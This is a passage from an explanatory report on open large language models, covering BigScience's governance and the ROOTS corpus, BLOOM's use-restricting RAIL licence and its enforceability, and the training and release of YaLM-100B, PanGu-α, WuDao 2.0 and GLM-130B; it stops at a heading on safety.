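Registration gave more than 1,200 people access to the project's communication channels, but Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the published results for only 365 of them, about 30%. This count probably misses people who shaped decisions in meetings without producing any text or code. The often-quoted figure of 38 countries comes from a map of where 308 of these 365 contributors lived, with the largest group in the United States. Many other registrants only watched. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, found that community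 leaders accepted such "lurking" as a safe way for newcomers to explore a project before contributing.

### Why the participants wanted their own model

Le Scao and colleagues write that before BigScience began, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China. They argue that the design of these models affects people's lives much as regulation does, but without the public consultation that regulation involves. They also say that English dominates training text because most researchers have been excluded from developing these models.

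The participants also wanted to study governance by practising it. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that a few modelling and engineering groups could have trained a multilingual model on an existing web collection. The larger project let lawyers, social scientists and engineers work together on a real model and raise social questions before training.

EleutherAI justified release more by its value to safety research, and a company could provide the same benefit by releasing its own model. BigScience cared about who chose the training text and set the rules, so a company's model would not have been enough, even with open weights.

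The two arguments therefore depend on different evidence. The safety case is weaker if a released model helps wrongdoers more than researchers, while BigScience's case is weaker if its participants had little real influence. BigScience considered misuse when it chose BLOOM's licence, but a fair process does not make a model safe to publish. Both groups, however, worried about concentrated power, and some members, including Stella Biderman, worked on both projects.

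### Consensus and the Ethical Charter

Most discussion took place in writing, on Hugging Face's Slack workspace and in shared documents, so that people in different time zones could take part. The chairs of the working groups met by video every two weeks. Engineers settled many technical questions on GitHub.

BigScience aimed for consensus rather than unanimity. Participants kept talking until they had dealt with every major objection, even if some still preferred another option. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, report that in a few cases participants could not agree and asked another core organiser to decide.

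This method was difficult to apply to the removal of personal information. Deleting every number that might identify someone would protect more people but also remove ordinary dates and figures that the model could learn from. Several working groups argued over the categories before agreeing on a list of patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers, for a program to find and replace.

The project's Ethical Charter took months of meetings every two weeks. It sets out five values:

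- **Inclusivity:** everyone should feel welcome and have equal access to the results.
- **Diversity:** the project should bring together different cultures, disciplines and institutions.
- **Reproducibility:** other scientists should be able to repeat the work.
- **Openness:** researchers should be able to join the project and see its results.
- **Responsibility:** contributors answer, individually and together, for the social and environmental effects of their work.

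The drafters wanted people with different moral traditions to be able to accept the charter. They based it on the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist without a fixed ranking. They also separated ends from means. Inclusivity, for example, is an end, and cooperation between disciplines is one means to it that a later version could replace. Few people joined the discussion until a first draft existed. The organisers used a questionnaire to adopt the final version so that busy members could take part.

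The charter let members object to any value and set no penalties for breaking the charter. It did not rank the values, so it could not settle conflicts between them. For instance, openness is a reason to publish all the training text, but responsibility towards the people who wrote it may require keeping some of it private. The data groups had to resolve that conflict themselves.

### How speakers chose the languages and sources

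The training text, called ROOTS, combined 498 datasets and totaled 1.61 terabytes. It covered 46 natural languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and 13 programming languages.

The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and sought out fluent speakers of each. On the advice of language communities, they expanded Swahili to a group of African languages, and Hindi and Urdu to a group of Indian ones. Three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they promised to select sources and guide the processing. This rule was meant to avoid a common problem with web datasets, in which software identifies the language and no speaker checks the result.

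Language coverage depended on who volunteered. BigScience's immediate goal in its charter was to cover the world's 20 most spoken languages, but ROOTS has no Russian, German or Japanese section.

To find sources, BigScience ran events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and LatinX in AI. Participants entered 252 sources in a public catalogue and proposed another 456 websites to widen the geographical range. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that text chosen by participants made up 62% of the final collection. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. The team included it because they were about a third short of the text they needed, and because leaving out web crawls would have made BLOOM harder to compare with other models.

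Native speakers also helped to clean the text. For each of the 13 languages taken from OSCAR, they set limits on features such as repeated words, unusual symbols and terms typical of pornographic spam, using an online tool that showed what each limit would remove. The filters discarded 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones, so a single setting for all languages would probably have worked badly. These percentages do not measure how much the speakers' choices improved the model.

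Through the same kind of inspection, reviewers noticed that a program used on other websites was deleting the text of news articles. The program deleted lines that appeared on many pages, on the assumption that they were menus or advertisements, but some sites had moved articles to new addresses, so the same text appeared on more than one page. The team then removed the duplicate pages first, and the program went back to deleting mostly menus.

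| Part of ROOTS | Size (gigabytes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16.2% |
| French | 208 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175 | 10.8% |
| 13 programming languages | 175 | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 79 | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 75 | 4.6% |
| 18 other languages, mostly Asian | 156 | 9.7% |
| 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa | 0.4 | 0.03% |

English makes up a much smaller share of ROOTS than of the Pile, but the count of 46 languages exaggerates the diversity of ROOTS. Nearly half of them are languages of sub-Saharan Africa, which together make up about one part in 4,000 of the text. Chitumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short novel. Speakers could choose among sources, but they could not make up for the lack of digital text in their languages. Laurençon and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on digitised sources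 favours privileged speakers and dialects.

### Protecting the people behind the text

BigScience's data governance group thought that researchers should be able to study a text collection without its owners having to give it away. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) proposes an international organisation to manage such collections. A newspaper or archive would sign an agreement with a data host in its region on how researchers could use its text. The host would store the text, judge requests for access and handle requests to remove material. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022) explains that a local host would know the owners' wishes better and usually work under the same laws.

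BigScience ran out of time to set up the organisation before training, so it took smaller steps. It asked some owners for permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could follow the terms of each. In January 2022, law students from around the world spent a week with the project and New York University's law faculty, studying the rules on copyright, privacy and research in nine jurisdictions. They produced a guide for researchers who collect text.

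BigScience could publish only 223 of the 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners. Researchers could apply to study the rest. EleutherAI, by contrast, had published the whole of the Pile. BigScience's approach gave text owners more protection, but outsiders who downloaded BLOOM could not freely search all of its training data.

The protection had large gaps. Laurençon and colleagues say it was nearly impossible to identify everyone whose writing appeared in the web crawl and ask for their consent. The program that removed personal details ran only on OSCAR, and the team knew it missed some. Much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web collection with the same consent problem. Permission therefore worked better for institutions with a recognisable owner than for private individuals who had posted online.

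### Who had influence, and what the process cost

Hugging Face had more power than the consensus rule suggests. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 projects. They found that between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked full-time on BigScience, that only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. The finding is more credible because one of the four authors works at Hugging Face, and it does not help the company's claim to have run an open project.

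Akiki and colleagues, who took part in BigScience, describe the same dependence on Hugging Face. BigScience never became a legal organisation, so it could not pay contributors or buy licences for text. Its volunteers had other jobs, and Hugging Face often stepped in when a deadline approached. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have succeeded without this help. The company benefited too. A BigScience interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the project had shaped Hugging Face's website and software.

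The participants' opinions are harder to judge, because only 24 people answered the closing survey. Most were computer scientists, and most had worked mainly with other computer scientists, despite the effort to mix disciplines. They liked the project's openness but complained about poor communication between groups, the dominance of English and the difficulty of joining late. Many wanted more central direction. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project, but dissatisfied people may have been less likely to reply.

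An EleutherAI member who spoke to Linåker and colleagues was more critical, saying that BigScience "was done by committee", which took a lot of work and time. The member thought committees produce compromise rather than real agreement. Ideally, the project would have agreed on rules for data, then found sources, then prepared the text, but the date of its supercomputer slot forced it to do much of this at once. A bug also limited the code in ROOTS to programs under GPL licences. A small company team could have made the same mistake, so it is weak evidence against collaboration.

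Even a better-run project might have met a limit that Suresh, Tseng and colleagues call the "participatory ceiling" in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024). Developers of a tool with one purpose, such as matching food donations, can find the people it will affect and involve them, but a general language model may affect almost anyone, in ways nobody can foresee. Suresh and colleagues therefore recommend involving people later, when a hospital, bank or newsroom adapts a model to a particular use. BigScience's experience partly supports them. Speakers had real control over concrete matters such as sources and filters in their own language, but much less over what others would do with BLOOM.

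### Later collaborative and public models

BigScience's most direct successor is BigCode, which builds models for writing computer code. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow lead the project. Like BigScience, it invited researchers from anywhere to join, but the two companies supply the computers. BigScience also led to a smaller project called BigLAM and to an EU-funded consortium on models for speech and text.

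Other projects borrowed parts of this approach or arrived at them independently. Aya, run by the non-profit arm of the Canadian company Cohere, attracted more than 3,000 contributors and covered 101 languages. It adapted a Google model instead of training one from scratch, so it didn't need a large supercomputer grant and volunteers could concentrate on their languages.

Publicly funded projects have mostly given the work to institutions. Germany's OpenGPT-X used taxpayer-funded computers to train Teuken-7B for the 24 official languages of the European Union, and its grant agreement divided the tasks among ten organisations. Linåker and colleagues date the project's proposal to 2021, before BLOOM existed, and say it arose from the wish for an open GPT-3, so OpenGPT-X is more a parallel project to BLOOM than a descendant of it. AI Singapore, which makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian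 languages, requires contracts for most outside contributions.

Switzerland's Apertus (2025) also fits this pattern. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with the national supercomputing centre. Like BLOOM, it is a multilingual model trained on a public supercomputer, but research institutions ran the project instead of an open group of volunteers.

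## Why does BLOOM's licence forbid some uses, and can such a licence work?

In its charter, BigScience committed to both openness and responsibility, but the usual ways of releasing a model did not combine the two. Apache 2.0, which EleutherAI had chosen, allows almost any use, while research-only terms like those of OPT-175B rule out commercial products. BigScience therefore let anyone download BLOOM and make money from it, but wrote a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use.

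The RAIL Initiative, a group founded in 2019 to promote licences that restrict how people use AI, helped with BLOOM's licence. The group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that its earlier licences covered source code and finished software. A language model raised new questions, such as what counts as a copy of it.

### What the licence grants and forbids

BigScience (2022) gives users a free, permanent and worldwide right to copy, change and distribute BLOOM, and to offer it as an online service. Users do not have to publish their changes, and BigScience claims no rights in the text they generate. The table summarises the 13 bans on use, which BigScience lists in an attachment to the licence.

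| Concern | What users may not do with BLOOM |
|---|---|
| Law | Break any law that applies to them |
| Harm to individuals | Harm or exploit minors; harass or defame people; impersonate them; spread personal details that could be used to hurt them |
| Deception | Spread provably false information in order to harm others; publish generated text without stating clearly that a machine wrote it |
| Discrimination | Disadvantage people for their social behaviour or predicted personality; discriminate on legally protected grounds; manipulate vulnerable groups in harmful ways |
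| High-stakes decisions | Let software alone make decisions that damage someone's legal rights; give medical advice or interpret medical results; produce information for policing, courts, immigration or asylum, such as crime predictions |

Some of these bans concern users with bad intentions. Others, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, reflect the model's technical limits. A well-meaning clinic could still hurt patients with a model that invents facts. Unlike Meta's licence for OPT-175B, the list covers disinformation but not military use.

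The bans also apply to derivatives of BLOOM, including fine-tuned versions and any model trained to imitate it. One way to do this is distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs or internal calculations. Without this rule, a user could train a copy on BLOOM's answers and ignore the bans. BigScience's source code stayed under Apache 2.0, so anyone can use it to train an unrelated model without these restrictions.

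BigScience also reserved the right to restrict BLOOM remotely when someone breaks the terms, and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. In practice, the right to restrict use remotely matters mainly for copies that a licensor hosts.

### What a company selling a fine-tuned BLOOM must do

Suppose a software company fine-tunes BLOOM to write letters to tenants and sells landlords access through an API. It owes BigScience no fee, and it can set its own price and keep its fine-tuned weights private. But the licence treats online access as distribution, so the company has the same duties as if it had handed over the files. It must write the licence's bans on certain uses into its contracts with landlords, tell them the bans apply and give them a copy of the licence.

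A landlord can use the service to draft a letter, but the letter must state that a machine wrote it. The landlord can't let the model end a lease without a human decision, because that would affect the tenant's legal rights. If the landlord trains another model to imitate the service, the bans apply to that model too.

Neither the tenant who receives the letter nor a stranger who finds such letters online and trains a model on them has agreed to the licence. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that terms of service bind at most the people who deal with the company. BLOOM's definition of a derivative would cover the stranger's model if it imitated BLOOM, but BigScience would struggle to hold the stranger to a contract.

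### Who enforces the bans?

It is unclear who could sue if a landlord used the service to harass a tenant. OpenRAIL-M, a later licence that copies the relevant wording from BLOOM's, requires distributors to include the bans as an "enforceable provision" in their contracts. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell could not tell who may enforce them. It might be only the company that sold the service, or also BigScience or the person harmed.

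The company must also "require" its users to comply. Mitchell thought he could argue either way on whether this means taking violators to court. He sketched a stronger licence that would oblige distributors to enforce the bans and report suspected violations, and would let victims sue. Another weakness of BLOOM's licence is that it names the "participants of BigScience" as the licensor. They have no legal organisation behind them, so it is hard to say who would hire a lawyer to enforce it.

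Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked on these licences at Hugging Face, considers this less of a problem. In *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023), he writes that enforcement "is not a duty" but an ability, and that every company that passes on the model acquires this ability along with the bans. He mainly expects the licences to establish norms. Developers already understand that the GPL, a common software licence, asks them to share their improvements, and he hopes they will come to see limits on harmful use similarly.

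Mitchell agrees that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people, but only those who can be identified and held to account. That is more likely to be true of the landlord and the software company than of an anonymous harasser. A licence can therefore give a company's lawyers a reason to reject a doubtful product, but it does little to stop people who never read it.

Nobody knows how often people obey the bans. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, support such licences but call tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". Software can identify the licensed code in a project, but it is much less able to detect whether the project breaks a ban on, say, discrimination.

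### Harmless uses that the licence forbids

A researcher with the username murawaki objected to the ban on unlabelled machine-generated text. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public discussion opened by the BigScience member yjernite, murawaki said the clause would outlaw research on linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text and can be used to get around censorship. A label would attract the attention that the sender wants to avoid. BigScience thanked murawaki and promised to discuss the problem.

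The clause applies to text "in any context", not just to steganography, so a novelist who published a paragraph written by BLOOM without a notice would break the licence. The medical ban is just as broad, with no exception for a doctor who checks the model's output.

The RAIL Initiative advises people whose intended use is harmless but forbidden to ask the licensor for permission. That is practical if the licensor is a company with a legal department. For BLOOM, a user would need permission from the participants of a volunteer project, and a censored dissident might not want to ask anyone.

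Later licences have narrowed BLOOM's clauses on medical use and on labelling generated text. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues released an online licence generator that adds ten standard bans to every licence and lets developers choose from 15 more. The standard terms allow medical use under professional supervision, and require software that talks to people on its own to disclose that it is not human. The broader requirement to label all generated text is optional, and only 18% of the licences made with the tool include it.

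Use bans can also deter people who don't intend to break them. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, note that a developer whose project contains GPL code may be unable to adopt an OpenRAIL licence, because the GPL's requirements can conflict with it. A developer who combines several models in one product may have to follow the strictest of their bans. Resolving either problem takes legal work, which a small team may avoid by choosing a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence.

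### Can anyone own a set of weights?

Copyright licences normally work because copying someone's work without permission is illegal. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and a user who breaks them loses that permission. BLOOM's licence follows this model. But Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not cover model weights, since a court could regard them as purely functional numbers rather than creative expression. If they are right, users would not need BigScience's permission to copy BLOOM.

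BigScience could still argue that a user had accepted a contract. Henderson and Lemley expect difficulties here too, because some US courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying what copyright leaves free. They conclude that such restrictions may rest on "a house of cards". Their analysis concerns US law, but BigScience's participants and users were spread around the world. The question was still open in 2026, when *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, described weights as fitting neither the law on creative works nor the law on inventions.

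By December 2024 no model developer had sued for money or an injunction over such terms, though some had suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley thought sexual images of real people, made without their consent, would have been a perfect test case. The licences of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit making such images, but people made them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models this way, but under California law rather than a model licence.

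The case supports Henderson and Lemley's advice to ban harmful uses by statute, because a public prosecutor does not need to own the model or have a contract with the offender. But statutes take time to pass, and in 2022 BigScience had few AI laws to rely on. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues defended licences partly as a way to fill that gap.

Some lawmakers have since combined the two approaches. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put hidden markers in AI-generated content. If they license their system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the markers working, and developers must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled them. The Act has much the same aim as BLOOM's labelling clause, but it also gives developers a legal duty to act on violations, which BLOOM's licence does not clearly do. It still depends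 on the revocation of a licence having some legal effect.

### Is BLOOM open source?

Since the 1980s, advocates of free software have insisted that people must be able to run a program for any purpose. They have practical as well as moral reasons, since an author cannot foresee every good use of a program. BLOOM's bans conflict with this principle. Murawaki's work on evading censorship is an example of a good use that a well-intended ban can prohibit.

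The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that certifies open source software licences, applied the same principle to AI in October 2024. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organisation wanted to stop "openwashing", in which companies call a model open source while restricting its use.

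Volunteers tested draft versions of the definition on 13 AI systems, though most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. The published results fall into these groups:

- **Passed:** EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5.
- **Would pass under another licence:** BLOOM, BigCode's StarCoder2 and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates.
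- **Lacked required components:** Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

BLOOM therefore failed the Open Source AI Definition only because of its licence, although BigScience had published fewer than half of its 498 datasets. The definition asks developers to release training data when possible but makes allowances for data they cannot share, and this allowance was its most disputed feature. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) criticised the definition on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software.

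The Free Software Foundation, which created the GPL, went further in April 2026 and called RAIL licences unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its argument that these licences do not require developers to share the training data and source code that users need to control their own computing. That is true, but Apache 2.0 and MIT do not require it either, and many developers release only weights under them. The foundation also objects to use bans specifically, arguing that denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good.

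Much of this dispute is about what to call restricted models. At a webinar summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some participants suggested "responsible source". BigScience's licence uses the term "open-access". With a different name, users would know what to expect, but it would still be unclear whether the bans prevent more harm than they cause.

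### From BLOOM to Stable Diffusion

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking the RAIL Initiative whether they could redistribute the model. The Initiative decided that the name "RAIL" did not make this clear and began to call such licences OpenRAIL. "Open" means that anyone can use and share the model free of charge, as long as the bans on certain uses continue to apply. OPT-175B's licence also restricted behaviour, but it did not qualify as OpenRAIL because it allowed only research use.

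BigScience and the RAIL Initiative then adapted BLOOM's licence for any kind of model and called the result OpenRAIL-M (the M stands for "model"). Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion under another adaptation of BLOOM's licence in 2022. Stable Diffusion became far more popular than BLOOM, and RAIL licences spread quickly on Hugging Face. The table gives McDuff and colleagues' counts.

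| Date | Models with a RAIL licence | Share of all models with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 (estimated from the share) | 12.1% |

These figures overstate how many developers chose the licence independently. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and publishes the result must apply the same bans to it, so one popular model can lead to thousands of others with the licence. Image generators were the most common type of model with such a licence in January 2024. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

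In 2025, McDuff and colleagues described adoption of RAIL licences as increasing. The number of models under these licences had grown, but their share had halved, while conventional open source licences covered 61.5%. The fall may have been steeper, because the 2025 paper uses "RAIL" for any licence with use bans, including Meta's Llama licences, which the 2024 count listed separately.

### Licences on later models

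The idea of banning certain uses has lasted better than BLOOM's licence itself. By 2025 Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and MiniMax-01 all came with such bans. Companies usually wrote their own terms, often with similar wording, and some added commercial conditions. Llama 2's licence, for example, requires a separate agreement with Meta if a product has more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that an OpenRAIL licence would not allow.

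McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences in 2024 and found 22 types of ban. Nearly all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts, but they differed on medicine and weapons. One of the four developers they interviewed had avoided modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the versions apart. The researchers argue for standard clauses that developers can combine, and the engineering association IEEE has since published a standard for such licences. The French government's digital regulation centre, PEReN, prefers open models whose licences exclude unethical use.

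Other developers released their models without banning any uses. By 2025 Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models were available under open source licences. Microsoft still asked users of Phi to consider the risks carefully, but the licence did not require it.

Several developers changed their minds about banning uses. Stable Diffusion's licence went from use bans to open source terms and back again. The Allen Institute dropped the use bans from the licence for Dolma, its training dataset, which allowed it to release the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released its reasoning model, R1, under the MIT licence in January 2025. Unrestricted releases weaken the bans on other models, because a company that finds one licence inconvenient can choose a comparable model without restrictions.

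## What did Chinese and Russian developers release at the 100-billion-parameter scale?

A month before BLOOM appeared, Yandex published YaLM-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model whose licence banned no uses. Tsinghua University followed in August 2022 with GLM-130B, under a licence closer to Meta's. Chinese developers had announced larger models in 2021 but released only part of that work.

### PanGu-α and WuDao 2.0

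In April 2021 a team from Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-sponsored institute in Shenzhen, announced PanGu-α, with versions of 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters (Zeng, Ren et al., 2021). The team trained them on Chinese text, using a cluster of 2,048 Huawei processors. It noted that people could use GPT-3 only through a limited API, and said it was still "seeking a proper way" to give outsiders access to PanGu-α.

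Peng Cheng Laboratory eventually released the two smaller versions of PanGu-α under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its *PanGu-α Introduction* links to both but not to the largest, usually called the 200B version. The laboratory explained that the largest model's files ran to terabytes and that testing was unfinished. Running the 200B version took 64 processors, while the smaller ones needed eight. A later list from the laboratory still has "stay tuned" in place of a link to the 200B version. Gao Wen's slides, *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*, nevertheless mark both the 200B and 13B versions as open. The download pages are better evidence, and they support this only for the 13B version.

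The 200B version was probably also weaker than its size suggests. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models, reports that the PanGu-α team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, although the team had prepared about 250 billion. By the usual formula, training on 40 billion tokens took about 5 × 10^22 operations, less than a sixth of GPT-3's total. The team ran its few-shot tests only on the two smaller versions and published samples of poetry, dialogue and fiction from the largest.

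WuDao 2.0 attracted more attention abroad. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored non-profit, announced it in mid-2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* reported that this was ten times as many as GPT-3 had. The comparison overstates the difference between the two, because WuDao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Ding and Xiao write that journalists had also mistaken a family of models for a single one. The family included separate models for language and for generating images, and no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

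BAAI published FastMoE, its software for training mixture-of-experts models. The interviewer in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022) could therefore say that much of WuDao 2.0's code was open source. But FastMoE didn't include WuDao 2.0's trained weights, and few outsiders had the computers to train a model of that size.

### YaLM-100B

Like GPT-3, YaLM-100B predicts the next token. Yandex trained it on 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text, including books and web pages. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *YaLM 100B*, training took 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or about 1.25 million GPU-hours.

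Anyone could download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. In the setup instructions in *YaLM 100B*, Yandex recommends 200 gigabytes of free disk space and says it had run the model on four 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs or eight older V100s. A university department with one such server could therefore use the model.

Yandex claimed that YaLM-100B was the largest GPT-like model freely available for English, according to Silicon Republic's *Russia's Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model*. The claim was reasonable in June 2022, since Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers it approved. It held for about a month, until BigScience released the larger BLOOM.

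Yandex gave reasons similar to Meta's for releasing its model. In a blog post quoted by Silicon Republic, the company argued that researchers and developers worldwide needed such models and that progress could slow without new research. Analytics India Magazine quoted Yandex's Popov as wanting the whole research community, not only the largest technology companies, to have access. Yandex already used other YaLM models in its search engine and voice assistant, Alice, so it could also benefit from improvements that outsiders published.

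Yandex released the model four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It cited research and access as its reasons and did not mention the war. It may also have hoped that a free model would win goodwill abroad or help it keep its engineers, but this is speculation.

### How GLM-130B learned

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the WuDao team, also led GLM-130B. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *GLM-130B* that the project began in December 2021, because GPT-3 was unavailable to most people and worked only in English. They wanted a dense model that anyone could download and run on a single server. At first no organisation would pay for a project whose results would be free. In April 2022 Zhipu AI, a start-up that employed some of the team, provided 96 servers with eight A100 GPUs each.

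The team trained the model from 6 May to 3 July on 400 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese. The English text came from the Pile, and much of the Chinese came from the WuDao project's WuDaoCorpora. By the usual formula, training took 3.12 × 10^23 operations, about the same as for GPT-3.

GLM-130B learned mainly by filling in blanks, whereas GPT-3 predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program replaced a stretch of text with a marker, and the model restored the missing tokens one by one and could use the text on both sides of the gap. In an example on the project's code page, *GLM-130B*, the text describes a man named Ng as an adjunct professor at a blank, then mentions that he once directed "its Stanford AI Lab". The model fills in "Stanford University". A model that reads only from left to right would have to fill the blank before seeing the lab's name.

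In 30% of these training sequences, the blanks averaged about three tokens. In the rest, one blank ran from some point in the text to its end, so the model also learned to continue a text as GPT-3 does. Another 5% of the training tokens came from 74 datasets of tasks written as instructions, such as summarising an article.

Without demonstrations, GLM-130B scored 80.2% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. When the team restricted it to reading in one direction, it did about as well as GPT-3 and OPT-175B. This suggests that most of its advantage on the test came from reading in both directions rather than from better data.

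### Keeping the training stable

The team had more than 30 failed trials at this scale before the final run. The team used the float16 number format partly because bfloat16 took about 15% more memory and did not work on older GPUs. Float16 had also given Meta trouble.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues noticed that training usually collapsed a few steps after a sudden jump in the size of the gradient. The cause was usually the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. Early in training, its gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. The team's remedy was to split the embedding into two parts:

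embedding used = α × embedding + (1 − α) × fixed copy of the embedding

The two parts add up to the original embedding, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the software calculates no gradient for the fixed copy, so the layer's gradient shrinks to α times its normal size. Setting α to 0.1 removed most of the spikes.

The team also changed how the model rescales numbers between layers and calculated part of the attention step in 32-bit precision, so the smaller gradient was only partly responsible for the training stability. The final run still diverged three times, all late in training, and shrinking the gradient even more helped it recover.

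### Running it on ordinary graphics cards

The team chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 260 of the server's 320 gigabytes of GPU memory. Models the size of OPT-175B and BLOOM needed a server with twice as much memory.

Few universities had even the smaller server, so the team compressed the weights to four bits each. The software rounds each weight to one of the 16 values that four bits can represent, then converts it back to a 16-bit number for calculation. This cut the memory needed to about 70 gigabytes, which four RTX 3090 gaming cards could hold. The cards took about eight seconds to generate 128 tokens, roughly twice as long as the A100 server.

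After the rounding, GLM-130B's score on LAMBADA fell only from 80.2% to 79.5%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed at 44.8%. The same method failed on BLOOM. Zeng, Liu and colleagues explain that some of BLOOM's weights were spread over a wider range, so the 16 levels had to be further apart and rounding caused larger errors.

### Published comparisons

The team compared GLM-130B with the other large models on tests of language, knowledge and bias. BIG-bench-lite is a set of 24 varied tasks. In the table, OPT-175B's LAMBADA score and both of BLOOM's scores are calculated from the gaps the team reported.

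| Test | Better score | GLM-130B | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, no demonstrations | Higher | 80.2% | 76.2% | 74.7% | 67.2% |
| MMLU, five demonstrations | Higher | 44.8% | 43.9% | – | 32.1% |
| BIG-bench-lite, no demonstrations | Higher | 13.3 | 4.4 | – | – |
| BIG-bench-lite, three demonstrations | Higher | 15.1 | 13.2 | – | – |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | Lower | 65.8 | 67.2 | 69.5 | – |
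| StereoSet, combined with language ability | Higher | 73.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 | – |

GLM-130B clearly beat BLOOM in English, but its lead over GPT-3 depends on the test. On MMLU it leads by less than one percentage point. On BIG-bench-lite its lead shrinks from nine points to two when both models are given three demonstrations. The team thinks its instruction datasets may partly explain this, because they taught GLM-130B to follow tasks without examples. The team avoided testing on those datasets, but GPT-3 had no such training.

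In Chinese, GLM-130B did better than Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model twice its size, on all 12 datasets the team tried.

The team took OPT-175B's scores from Meta's paper because its own applications for the model, according to a footnote, "have not been approved for months". Meta's screening delayed a university group doing the kind of comparison Meta said it wanted.

### Was GLM-130B open?

Tsinghua's paper calls the weights "publicly accessible" and open to anyone interested, but an appendix mentions "granting model weight to applicants" who first accept a licence. Ding and Xiao applied for access and describe the screening as relatively stringent. Applicants had to state their background and how they intended to use the model.

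GLM-130B was therefore a gated model with open code. The confusion arises partly because the project had two licences. Its code was under Apache 2.0, and Ecosyste.ms, which catalogues software projects, lists only that licence. The weights came under GLM-130B Model Team's *The GLM-130B License*, which allows only non-commercial research. It forbids:

- commercial, military or illegal use
- any act that "may undermine China's national security and national unity"
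- harm to the public interest or to people's rights and interests.

The team could revoke the licence, and any dispute would go to a court in Beijing under Chinese law. The clause on national unity is so broad that a foreign researcher studying what the model wrote about Taiwan, for example, could not be sure the licence allowed them to publish the results.

The ban on commercial use also conflicts with the paper, which suggests that small companies could run GLM-130B on their own hardware and adapt it for customer service. Under the licence, they would have needed separate permission.

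### What the developers said about safety

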